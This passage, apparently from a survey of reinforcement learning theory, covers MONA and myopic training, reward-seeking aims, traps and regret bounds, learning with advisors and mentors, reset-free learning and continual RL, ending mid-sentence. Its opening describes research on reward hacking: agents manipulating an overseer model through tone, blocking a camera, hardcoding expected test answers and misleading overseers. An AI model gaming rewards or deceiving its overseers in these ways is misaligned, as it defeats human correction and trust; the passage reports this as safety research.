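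In another loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the score of its decision served as the approval. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed model. The learning horizon was still one step, but the reward now depended on the later result, much as it did through the outer loop in Krueger's experiments. Choosing among several MONA agents by their final results could have a similar effect.

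MONA gives up some performance in return, because an agent can't learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer doesn't see the point of its steps. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take one step, such as writing code that lists the expected test answers, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' hacks.

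The horizon can also span several steps, which gives the agent more room to find good strategies and to hack the reward. In the grid world, a longer horizon often compensated for poor advice from the overseer, but beyond a certain length the agent blocked the camera.

### What training rewards and what the agent pursues

An episode boundary limits which consequences training can reward, but it does not directly determine what the trained system tries to achieve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. Because the coin was always there in training, running to the right earned the same reward as looking for the coin, and the agent learned to run to the right instead.

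The same ambiguity applies to how far ahead an agent's aims extend. Suppose an agent in the workshop trains in five-day episodes with a new machine every Monday. It may learn to maximise the week's earnings, or it may learn to keep machines in good condition. Training will discourage the second aim on Thursdays and Fridays, when a service costs more than it brings in before the weekend. But it can't discourage an aim that extends beyond the week if pursuing it doesn't reduce the week's reward, or if the agent earns the full reward now because it expects this to serve that aim later.

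Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. MONA removes the reward for hacks that take several steps, but a model might still pursue them for other reasons, such as a character its developers gave it. Short-sighted training can also produce far-sighted behaviour without any such aim, as when language models trained only to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs.

An agent that cares about reward may not care about the reward that the training code defines. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between AIs that want a high reward in the current episode, AIs that want each action reinforced, and AIs that want developers to deploy them, whatever their reward. The last kind has a reason to look beyond the episode. A separate Redwood Research post considers whether a reward-seeking AI might respond to the prospect of a reward computed long after the episode, for example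 by a much more capable AI. Ending the episode in the training code would not rule this out, because the response would depend on what the AI had come to count as reward.

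## When mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that misjudges an action can usually correct the error when it faces the same choice again. It loses that chance if the action leads into a *trap*, a state or set of states that it can't leave and where its reward is worse.

Researchers measure the damage by *regret*, the reward an agent loses over its whole run by not following the best policy for its environment from the start. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and the agent has learned its environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a situation in which regret must grow in proportion to time.

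### Two doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors on its first step. Behind one door it will receive a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other a reward of 0. The better door is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, and the agent can't observe anything beforehand that distinguishes the two worlds.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's rule picks the left door. Because the worlds look the same before the choice, $p$ is the same in both. Over $T$ steps, the agent's expected total reward is $pT$ in the first world and $(1-p)T$ in the second. These add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or less. An agent that knew which world it was in would earn $T$. Any rule therefore loses, in expectation, at least half of the attainable reward in one of the two worlds, however long it runs and however much it computes. Tossing a fair coin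 gives the best guarantee, an expected reward of $T/2$ in both worlds, but any single run still earns either $T$ or nothing.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The difficulty is irreversibility, not credit assignment. An agent that receives 0 after its first step knows which action was responsible and, if these are the only two possible worlds, also knows what the other action would have earned. It can't use this knowledge because it never gets a second try.

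A reset gives the agent a second try. If the agent returned to the doors every ten steps, it would lose at most ten in total, because it would pick the right door from the second episode on.

### A machine that can break for good

Most real traps are less extreme than this. For example, an agent might be able to run a machine carefully for a reward of 10 a day or fast for 12 a day. Each day the machine runs fast, there is a 1% chance that it breaks down that evening, and nobody can repair or replace it. Always running it fast for $T$ days earns $1200\,(1-0.99^T)$ on average.

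| Days | Always fast | Always careful |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.8 | 50 |
| 38 | 380.9 | 380 |
| 39 | 389.1 | 390 |
| 365 | 1,169 | 3,650 |

Fast running has the higher expected total for periods of up to 38 days, and careful running does for longer periods. If the agent can switch along the way, the best plan for a fixed period is to run the machine carefully until 19 days remain and then run it fast. If the period never ends, fast running averages 0 a day, because the machine is certain to break eventually.

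Even over an infinite horizon, discounting can give the breakdown too little weight to deter the agent. Always running fast is worth $12/(1-0.99\gamma)$ and always running carefully is worth $10/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent prefers running fast whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.952. With a discount rate of 0.9, a common choice in small examples, an agent that knows everything about the machine will still run it fast, even though this will eventually break it.

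Resets also hide the permanence of a breakdown. An agent that trains in five-day episodes, with a new machine every Monday, will learn to run its machines fast, which is correct in training. The resets also make the risk easy to measure. To estimate a 1% daily chance of breakdown with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, the agent needs about 2,500 days of fast running, in which it breaks about 25 machines. An agent with a single machine can't collect this evidence, because the first breakdown ends the experiment.

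Ergodicity fails here because the environment has no way back from Broken. If the agent always runs fast, the chain has exactly one recurrent class, the state Broken. Averages still converge, and the average over time in one workshop is 0, as is the average over many workshops on a late enough day. If the agent always runs carefully, the chain has two recurrent classes, because a working machine keeps working and a broken one stays broken.

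Exploration makes the problem worse. If the agent gives every action the small minimum probability that Marbach and Tsitsiklis recommended, Broken is the only state that is recurrent under every policy. Their theorem still applies, but it guarantees nothing useful, because every such policy has an average reward of 0 and so the gradient is zero everywhere. The minimum probability only determines how long the machine lasts. If the agent runs the machine fast on one day in a hundred, the machine lasts 10,000 days on average.

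Baumann and colleagues give a similar example in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for each time step. A safe route takes 20 steps. A direct route takes 10 but leads through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% risk that someone destroys the robot. On the first trip, the direct route earns about 89 points on average and the safe one earns 80, but a robot that keeps taking the direct route will almost surely be destroyed.

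If the robot makes the same number of trips by either route, the safe route has the higher expected total reward from 23 trips on. If the routes are instead compared over a fixed time, with each trip starting as soon as the last one ends, the direct route allows twice as many trips, and the safe route catches up only after about 1,900 time steps.

Baumann and colleagues present the robot as a case of non-ergodic rewards. It meets their strict definition, because the average over many robots on the first trip is 89 while the average over a single endless run is 0. But the two averages converge at late times, because the direct route's chain is aperiodic and has only one recurrent class. Unlike in the coin game, no lucky minority keeps the expected value high, so an agent that maximised long-run average reward would choose correctly. Another of their conditions better describes the robot's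 difficulty. It requires every state to be *escapable*, meaning that the agent can leave it and reach the states where the best policy would keep the agent.

### Finite diameter

Most theory assumes that there are no traps. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) assume that the diameter $D$, the average travel time between the two most distant states, is finite. This is the same as assuming that the process is communicating. The diameter is five days for the machine that wears out and infinite for the one that can break permanently.

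The UCRL2 algorithm works in phases. At the start of each phase, it picks the decision process with the highest achievable average reward among those that are statistically plausible given its experience, then follows the best policy for that process. The phase ends when the agent has taken some action in some state as often during the phase as in all earlier phases combined. If the actual reward is lower than the chosen process predicts, the agent's new experience makes that process less plausible.

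For rewards between 0 and 1, $S$ states and $A$ actions, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

This grows only a little faster than the square root of time, so the loss per step goes to zero. But the constants are large. For the machine that wears out, the bound guarantees a loss below 1 a day, with 95% confidence, only after about 1.2 billion days. The bound has to hold for the hardest process of that size, so an actual run should do far better.

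They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. For any algorithm and any large enough $S$, $A$ and $D$, there is a process in which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided that $T$ is at least $DSA$. At $T = DSA$ this bound equals $0.015\,T$, an average loss of 0.015 per step. This loss can last longer when the diameter is larger, and it never ends if the agent falls into a trap. The diameter matters because an agent that explores may wander into a bad part of the environment and need up to $D$ steps to get out.

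Later work relaxed the assumption only slightly. *REGAL* (2012) extends the bounds to weakly communicating processes and replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity, the gap between the highest and lowest relative values under the best policy. Jaksch and colleagues point out that the agent must know an upper limit on this quantity to get the full benefit. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that without such knowledge, no efficient algorithm can keep its regret logarithmic in time. In its example, a better state takes $1/\varepsilon$ steps to reach on average, or can't be reached if $\varepsilon$ is 0. The agent can't tell a very small $\varepsilon$ from zero, so it can't safely stop looking. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), which studies the best possible long-run regret, still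 assumes a finite diameter.

Such an algorithm does badly when the assumption is false. UCRL2 selects actions that might turn out well, so it will try an untested action precisely because it has no data on what follows. Kosoy observes that algorithms with low regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Recoverability

Diameter needs a finite list of states. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, state a condition that also covers environments in which the agent sees only part of the state and never has the same history twice. Write $V^*(h_t)$ for the best discounted return the agent can still achieve after the history $h_t$, divided by the total weight of the remaining rewards so that it stays on the scale of a single reward. An environment is *recoverable* if

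$$\sup_\pi \Big|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\big[V^*(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*(h_t)\big] \Big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi$ is any policy at all. In words, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until time $t$ and then switches to the best policy must do almost as well from then on as one that followed the best policy throughout.

How strong this condition is depends on the discounting. With a constant $\gamma$ of 0.9, the machine that wears out does not meet it, even though a single service undoes all damage. A Worn machine is worth 12.7 less than a Good one, or 1.27 on the scale of a daily reward, and this gap is the same on day 10,000 as on day 10. The condition holds if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, because one service then matters less and less. Leike and colleagues show that this is enough for any finite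 weakly communicating process, even a partially observed one. One suitable weight for the reward at step $t$ is $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. At step 10,000, about 95% of the remaining weight is then in the next 600 steps, and at step 1,000,000 the same share is in the next 6,000.

They then prove that regret grows more slowly than time if three conditions hold:

- The environment is recoverable.
- The weights are positive and never increase, and the distance the agent looks ahead grows more slowly than time.
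- The agent's expected shortfall from $V^*$, measured from wherever it has got to, shrinks to zero.

The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't show how long the agent will take. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment perfectly can have regret that grows in proportion to time. For example, with a discount rate of 0.9, the best discounted policy runs the machine that can break fast, and after the breakdown the agent gets 10 a day less, forever, than if it had run the machine carefully.

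### Counting errors only along the agent's own path

The last of these conditions measures the agent's shortfall against the best possible performance from its current state. Used alone as a measure of success, this shortfall ignores the lasting loss that a trap causes. Suppose the agent breaks its machine on day 30. Ordinary regret grows by 10 a day from then on. Compared with the best anyone could do with a broken machine, the agent loses nothing from day 31, so its performance counts as perfect.

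Several common measures have this property. Kosoy describes a version of episodic regret for tasks without true resets, which compares the agent with a policy that behaves as the agent did in all earlier episodes and optimally in the current one. A fatal mistake then counts as the loss of one episode's reward, because in later episodes the comparison policy has made the same mistake. Jaksch and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier definition of regret for discounted rewards. If the discount rate is 0, any policy that takes the largest immediate reward has no regret by that definition, even if it never reaches the states with larger rewards.

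### AIXI and its prior

An agent might avoid the wrong door if it started with beliefs about what lay behind each. AIXI starts with a *prior*, which weights every computable environment by how plausible it is before the agent has any experience. It updates these weights as it observes more and picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward, so it goes through the door more likely to be good under its prior. If the prior gives the left door a 90% chance of being good, the agent's *expected* loss under that prior is 10% of the attainable reward, but it still loses everything if the right door is the good one.

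AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, so it depends on the programming language used to describe them. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can matter forever, although researchers had hoped its effect would fade as the agent gained experience. AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct its prior, so with a bad one it can behave very badly without finding out.

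The clearest case is a *dogmatic* prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that such a prior can make AIXI stick to any given computable policy as long as the policy's expected rewards don't fall too close to zero. For example, the prior may give a weight of 99% to worlds in which any departure from the policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. Even if a departure would bring the maximum reward of 1 in all other worlds, its expected value is only 0.01 per step. An agent that earns more than that by following the policy will keep following it, so it never sees evidence against its belief. Even if the trap doesn't exist, the agent's belief in it does as much lasting harm as a real trap would.

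An agent with a reasonable prior can also stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a discount rate of 0.9 and two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 for ever, and the agent assigns a prior probability of one half to its giving 0 for ever. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 per step, so the agent should explore. But if it has tried the action at step 100 and received 0, the probability that the action will always give 0 has risen to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the first action. An agent that reasons correctly therefore stops trying the second action, even if that action starts to give 1 at step 200.

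Leike and Hutter concluded that their results undermine all existing optimality claims for AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats this conclusion and notes that extra exploration can repair the failure to converge. But extra exploration is dangerous in a world with traps.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved how dangerous this is for *asymptotically optimal* agents, which must end up behaving as well as possible from their current position in every computable environment. The strong form of asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall from the best achievable value to go to zero with probability 1. The weak form requires only that the shortfall's average over time go to zero with probability 1.

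One such agent uses *Thompson sampling*. It draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment until most of the discounted weight has passed, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that this agent's expected shortfall goes to zero. Another agent, Inq, explores more often when it expects to learn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that Inq meets the strong condition if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

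The theorem assumes that there is *no heaven*, which means that the agent's prospects never approach the maximum reward at every step for ever. Take any event that the agent could bring about, such as its own destruction. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either brings it about or reaches a point after which it can no longer do so. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times, although it keeps getting the opportunity. There is another computable environment that behaves in exactly the same way up to that point but pays the maximum reward for ever after one more try.
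2. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it would also decline the extra try in the second one and fall short of the best achievable value there for ever. An asymptotically optimal agent is not allowed to do this in any environment, so it must try every course of action infinitely often.
3. If a course of action has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

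An agent of this kind would have to keep running the breakable machine fast from time to time, in case the next fast day led to permanent riches. It could do so less and less often, but the machine has only a 5% chance of surviving 300 fast days. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he never did, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

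For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or the agent stops regularly encountering opportunities for it.

The title's phrase "killed or incapacitated" is somewhat stronger than the theorem. An agent counts as incapacitated once it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent in the real world always has such opportunities, so losing them would mean a great loss of ability. But if the owner of the workshop fitted a guard that made breakdowns impossible, the agent would be incapacitated in this sense and the workshop would be better off. The theorem does show that the agent doesn't stop taking a deadly risk of its own accord.

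Given this result, an agent that learns only by trial and error has two poor options. It can explore as AIXI does, avoiding whatever is dangerous according to its prior and perhaps staying wrong forever. Or it can explore enough to correct any prior, and fall into every trap it can reach.

### Asking someone who knows

Both options assume that the agent can learn about an action only by taking it, but people rarely learn about deadly risks this way. An agent with a mentor can learn that an action is safe without being the first to try it. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she may break an arm but not her neck.

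In Kosoy's version, which she calls *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand over any decision to an advisor, watch what the advisor does and see the result. The advisor may be mediocre, but in every state it must never take an action that lowers the value achievable in the long run, and it must take a long-term optimal action with a probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor, and one of which is true. The states and actions are also finite. The agent then proceeds as follows:

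1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action in this state under *every* hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs and strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, at a small risk of striking off the true one.

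At the two doors, the agent delegates to the advisor, and the advisor goes through the good one. The agent doesn't run the breakable machine fast until it is sure that the advisor would sometimes do so. If the advisor meets the conditions, the agent never becomes sure of this, so it never runs the machine fast.

Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most as $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is about how many steps ahead the agent looks. If it looks 16 times as far ahead, the bound on total regret grows by a factor of 8, so the bound on loss per step halves, while the number of delegations roughly doubles. Regret here is measured against following the best policy from the start, so the agent can end up doing much better than its advisor. But the assumptions are strict. A mechanic who runs the machine fast even once in ten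 years fails the first condition. The bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so a list 100 times as long makes them at least 1,000 times larger.

Cohen and colleagues drop the finite lists. Their agent, Mentee, considers all computable environments and defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The mentor need not be close to optimal. However, the guarantee compares the two only from positions that Mentee reaches. If Mentee has already broken the machine, it is compared with a mentor who has the same broken machine and could do no better with it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it may still enter a trap by acting on a mistaken belief.

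They tested an approximation of Mentee in a grid of 100 cells with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

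### Knowing when to ask

If no situation ever recurs exactly, the agent needs some other way to decide when the mentor's earlier advice still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume *local generalisation*: what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action. For some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

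$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

If $L$ is 0.5 and the distance between the situations is 0.01, copying the earlier advice adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

The agent aims to make the *product* of these probabilities as high as the mentor's, because the product is the chance of surviving the whole run. This is much harder than making the average risk small. If an agent runs for $T$ steps with an added risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each, its average risk and its chance of survival both go to zero as $T$ grows. With 100 steps, the added risk is 10% per step and the chance of survival is about 0.003%.

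Plaut and colleagues first prove that local generalisation is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor on only a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The small risks it takes without asking add up. The agent can succeed if it also knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. A class is simple enough if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which means roughly that an opponent who chooses the situations can force a good learner to make only a limited number of mistakes. Even rules like "run fast if the load is below some limit" fail this test, because the opponent can always choose a load between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be unsafe. For such rules, Plaut and colleagues use a weaker measure of simplicity, the *VC dimension*, but also assume that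 no opponent can choose the situations so precisely. Under either condition, the added risk over the whole run and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero as the run gets longer.

That result covers only survival. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends it to reward, in decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The comparison between the agent and the mentor is fair because both start from the same state and then follow their own paths, so the agent's regret includes everything it loses by falling into a trap. Plaut and colleagues prove that both regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than time, and believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states.

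The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If a state takes $n$ numbers to describe, the bound on regret grows with time to the power of $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$. Halving the bound on regret per step requires a run 16 times as long when $n = 1$, and about four million times as long when $n = 10$. Regret is also measured against the mentor, not the best policy. Unlike Kosoy's advisor, this mentor may make fatal mistakes, but then the guarantee does not rule out the agent making them too.

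## Learning without resets, and in worlds that do not repeat

A robot that practises closing a door needs the door to be open at the start of every attempt, and usually a person has to reopen it. Resets take almost no effort in a simulator, but training can take thousands or millions of attempts, and paying someone to reset a real door that many times is impractical. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) remark that robots collect data quickly enough while they are running, but they collect none while they wait for someone to reset them.

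### Learning to undo the task

Their agent learns two policies and alternates between them. The forward policy attempts the task, and the *reset policy* then tries to return everything to a start state. The reset policy has its own reward, which is high in states that resemble the start. For a walking robot, these are states where it stands upright near where it began. If the reset works, the next attempt starts like an ordinary episode.

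The agent also uses the reset policy's critic to avoid states from which it may not be able to return. Before carrying out an action of the forward policy, it checks the critic's prediction for that action, and if the prediction is too low, the reset policy takes over at once. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the critic predicts the probability of a successful reset, and a threshold of 0.4 blocks any action for which that probability is below 40%. Predictions for unfamiliar states are unreliable, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 critics from different random starting points and combined their predictions. A person intervenes only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

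In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward, but was somewhat slower. A simulated cheetah that ran along a cliff needed about a tenth of the resets and ended up with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck after a fall.

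Another test showed why a reset policy is useful even when every mistake can be undone. The agent had to swing a ball into a cup and earned a reward of 1 for every step the ball stayed there. With only a forward policy, the agent caught the ball once and kept it in the cup, so it earned the maximum reward but never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup. It could reach every state from every other, but had no reason to return to the states it still needed to learn about. With a reset policy, it dropped the ball and practised catching it again.

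All of these experiments were simulations, in which the program could directly compare the current state with the start state. A real robot would have to judge from its sensors whether the reset had worked. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has needed rescuing from that state or a similar one. The method therefore reduces the number of bad mistakes but doesn't help with mistakes that can't be repaired.

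### Six tasks with few resets

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EARL, a benchmark of six simulated robot tasks for comparing methods of this kind. Ordinary benchmarks reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, but EARL resets it only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, which would mean a human visit every few hours or days.

Strictly speaking, even rare resets can make a world ergodic. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a reset, the influence of the starting state falls below 1% within about 460,000 steps, whatever the agent does. But if a robot arm pushes its object out of reach, it will still take 100,000 steps on average for a reset to bring the object back.

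The table shows how well the final policies did on three of the tasks when tested from the usual start states. The maximum score is 1, and each figure is an average over five runs.

| Training method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Few resets, ordinary algorithm | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Few resets, forward and reset policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
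| Few resets, seeking unfamiliar states between attempts (R3L) | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Few resets, a curriculum of practice tasks (VaPRL) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The special methods did well on the two easier tasks and failed almost completely on the peg task. Those tested in a simulated kitchen made no progress there either. Sharma and colleagues write that R3L also beat frequent resets with a four-legged robot walking in a pen, but their results table shows the opposite, with returns of about −186 for R3L and −42 for frequent resets.

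They attribute the failures to the loss of resets, which keep the agent near the places that matter for the task. Without resets, the gripper drifted into the corners of the table and the peg got stuck around the goal box. Where learning did succeed, this wandering helped the policy handle varied starting positions. When the mug task began from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37% of its performance, compared with 14% for forward and reset policies and 2% for VaPRL.

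An agent's reward during training can be a poor guide to what it has learned. On the door task, an agent can collect a lot of reward by staying next to a closed door. The ordinary algorithm with few resets averaged 0.37 per step during training, slightly more than the method with a reset policy, but when tested from an open door it scored 0, while the method with a reset policy scored 1.

Sharma and colleagues also took a standard actor-critic algorithm and gradually made resets rarer, from every 1,000 steps to every 200,000. Its performance collapsed even with a simulated cheetah running on an endless plane, where the agent has nothing to undo before trying again. They attribute this to bootstrapping, in which the algorithm learns each prediction from the next one, because the chain of predictions now ran for many thousands of steps. The cheetah learned normally again when they broke the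 chain by treating every 1,000th step as the end of the task, even though this kind of false ending can teach an agent to neglect its machine. The same change didn't help a simulated fish that had to reach a target, because the fish had to swim away from the target before it could practise again.

### A single life

A robot searching a collapsed building for an object only has to find it once, so it doesn't need a policy that can find it repeatedly. In *You Only Live Once* (2022), Chen, Sharma and colleagues call learning for such tasks *single-life* reinforcement learning. The agent has one uninterrupted attempt in an unfamiliar situation, but it can draw on experience from a related one, such as the same building before it collapsed.

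In this setting, the agent most needs to get out of unfamiliar states quickly, because nobody will return it to a familiar one. The setting doesn't entirely remove the need for repetition, since the agent's earlier experience can come from ordinary training with resets.

### Does the whole world have to mix?

Demski argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that the real world would take until the heat death of the universe to mix. That objection is about the world as a whole, whereas a robot in a laboratory can at least put its objects back.

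A much smaller world can have the same problem. Suppose the owner of the workshop writes each day's takings in a ledger and throws pages away after fifty years. If we count the ledger as part of the state, the workshop's initial state affects its later states for fifty years. If he never throws a page away, no state ever repeats. But the ledger has no effect on the machine, so an agent that looks only at the machine learns as fast as it would without the ledger.

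So, as in the workshop with 100 machines, the features that the agent uses to choose its actions have to recur. Its rewards also have to settle to an average, but everything else can keep changing. For example, the position of the cheetah on the endless plane never recurs, but the posture of its legs does, and this is enough for it to improve its running.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022) turned this reply into a regret bound in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*. Their agent sorts its possible histories into a limited number of *agent states* and uses a form of Q-learning on them. The bound depends on the number of agent states and on the *reward-averaging time*, and it does not grow with the complexity of the environment. The reward-averaging time is roughly the most that a policy's expected total reward over any period can differ from its long-run average reward multiplied by the length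 of the period, whatever happened beforehand.

For the machine, the best policy averages a reward of 7.5 a day. An agent that starts on a Worn morning gets −5 on the first day, which is 12.5 below average. Over any number of days, its expected total reward stays within 12.5 of what the average rate would give. The reward-averaging time is therefore 12.5 in units of reward, which is less than two days' average reward, and it is the same with or without the ledger.

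### Where this reply fails

The reply depends on the agent's states separating the situations that need different actions. Suppose half of the workshop's machines are sturdy and wear out with probability 0.2 a day, while the other half are fragile and wear out with probability 0.9. Servicing a machine whenever it is Worn earns an average of 7.5 a day for a sturdy machine but only 2.9 for a fragile one, which would earn 4 a day if left Worn. An agent that sees only Good or Worn can do no better than service every Worn machine, which averages 5.2 a day per machine. If it could tell the two kinds apart, it would average 5.75. More experience cannot close this gap of 0.55 while the agent has only those two states.

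Dong and colleagues' bound allows for a permanent loss of this kind, which depends on how badly the agent's states distort the values of its actions. The agent could reduce the loss by remembering, for instance, how long each machine lasted after its last service. But if it distinguishes more situations, it visits each agent state less often and takes longer to learn.

Slow changes in prices make this bound too pessimistic, as they do the bound based on mixing time. If high prices add 1 a day to the takings for twenty years and low prices subtract 1 a day for the next twenty, the total can rise about 7,300 above its long-run average. The reward-averaging time then rises from 12.5 to at least 7,300.

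Demski's objection still holds where the agent's own actions have lasting effects on reward, as with a well that takes decades to refill. If the agent can permanently break its only machine, there may be no single value that its average reward settles to. Many lasting changes in the real world, such as new entries in a ledger, are harmless because they don't affect reward, but some do affect it.

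### Worlds that seem to change

The rules of the world can also change while the agent is learning, for example if a new supplier delivers worse parts. Baumann and colleagues add that the environment can appear to change when several agents learn at once. Each agent's policy affects the others' rewards, so the same behaviour can earn a high reward this month and a low one the next, even though the physical rules are the same.

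According to the *big world hypothesis*, which Javed and Sutton set out in 2024, the real world is so much richer than what any agent can store and compute that it will normally seem to change unpredictably, even if its rules are fixed.

The workshop example shows how this happens. Suppose sturdy and fragile machines arrive in monthly batches, chosen at random, and the agent can store only one rule for what to do with a Worn machine. If it settles on servicing, it averages 5.2. If it keeps tracking how long its machines last and adjusts the rule after each delivery, it can recover some of the missing 0.55. It then never finishes learning, even though the way machines arrive and wear out stays the same.

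*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) describes this effect in general terms. Limited computation restricts how much information an agent can use to make decisions, so the agent can benefit from adapting forever, even in a stationary environment. Its regret per step typically does not shrink to zero. The agent must also keep useful old knowledge while leaving enough room for new knowledge, a problem known as the *stability-plasticity dilemma*.

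### A case for new foundations

*Continual reinforcement learning* studies agents that should never stop learning, though the field has no agreed definition of it. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that four habits are holding it back:

- describing the environment as a Markov decision process, usually an ergodic or communicating one
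- treating a fixed product, such as an optimal policy, as the goal of learning
- measuring success by the expected sum of rewards
- testing on episodic tasks.

They think each habit makes the others hard to give up. Finding an optimal policy requires conditions under which one exists and can be learned, and the usual test tasks meet those conditions. AlphaGo and the poker program DeepStack, for example, were both trained first and then evaluated after learning had stopped. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) had already criticised the field for treating learning as finding a solution instead of as adaptation.

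Elelimy and colleagues replace the decision process with a *history process*. The environment is any rule that turns the whole history so far, together with the agent's next action, into probabilities for the next observation. No state has to recur. Because the future need not resemble the past in such a world, they make claims only in hindsight, as researchers do for bandit problems in which an opponent sets the payouts. In a bandit problem, such a claim might be that the agent did nearly as well as it would have by always pulling the best single lever.

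### Deviation regret

Their measure of success is called *deviation regret*. After every step, the agent faces a new "world", which is the environment as it stands given everything that has happened. Let $\sigma$ be the agent's learning rule, which picks a policy for each history, and let $\phi$ be a *deviation*, a systematic change to those policies. One example is to replace all of them with a single fixed policy. Write $G_t^H$ for the discounted reward over the $H$ steps from time $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ for the history before it. Then

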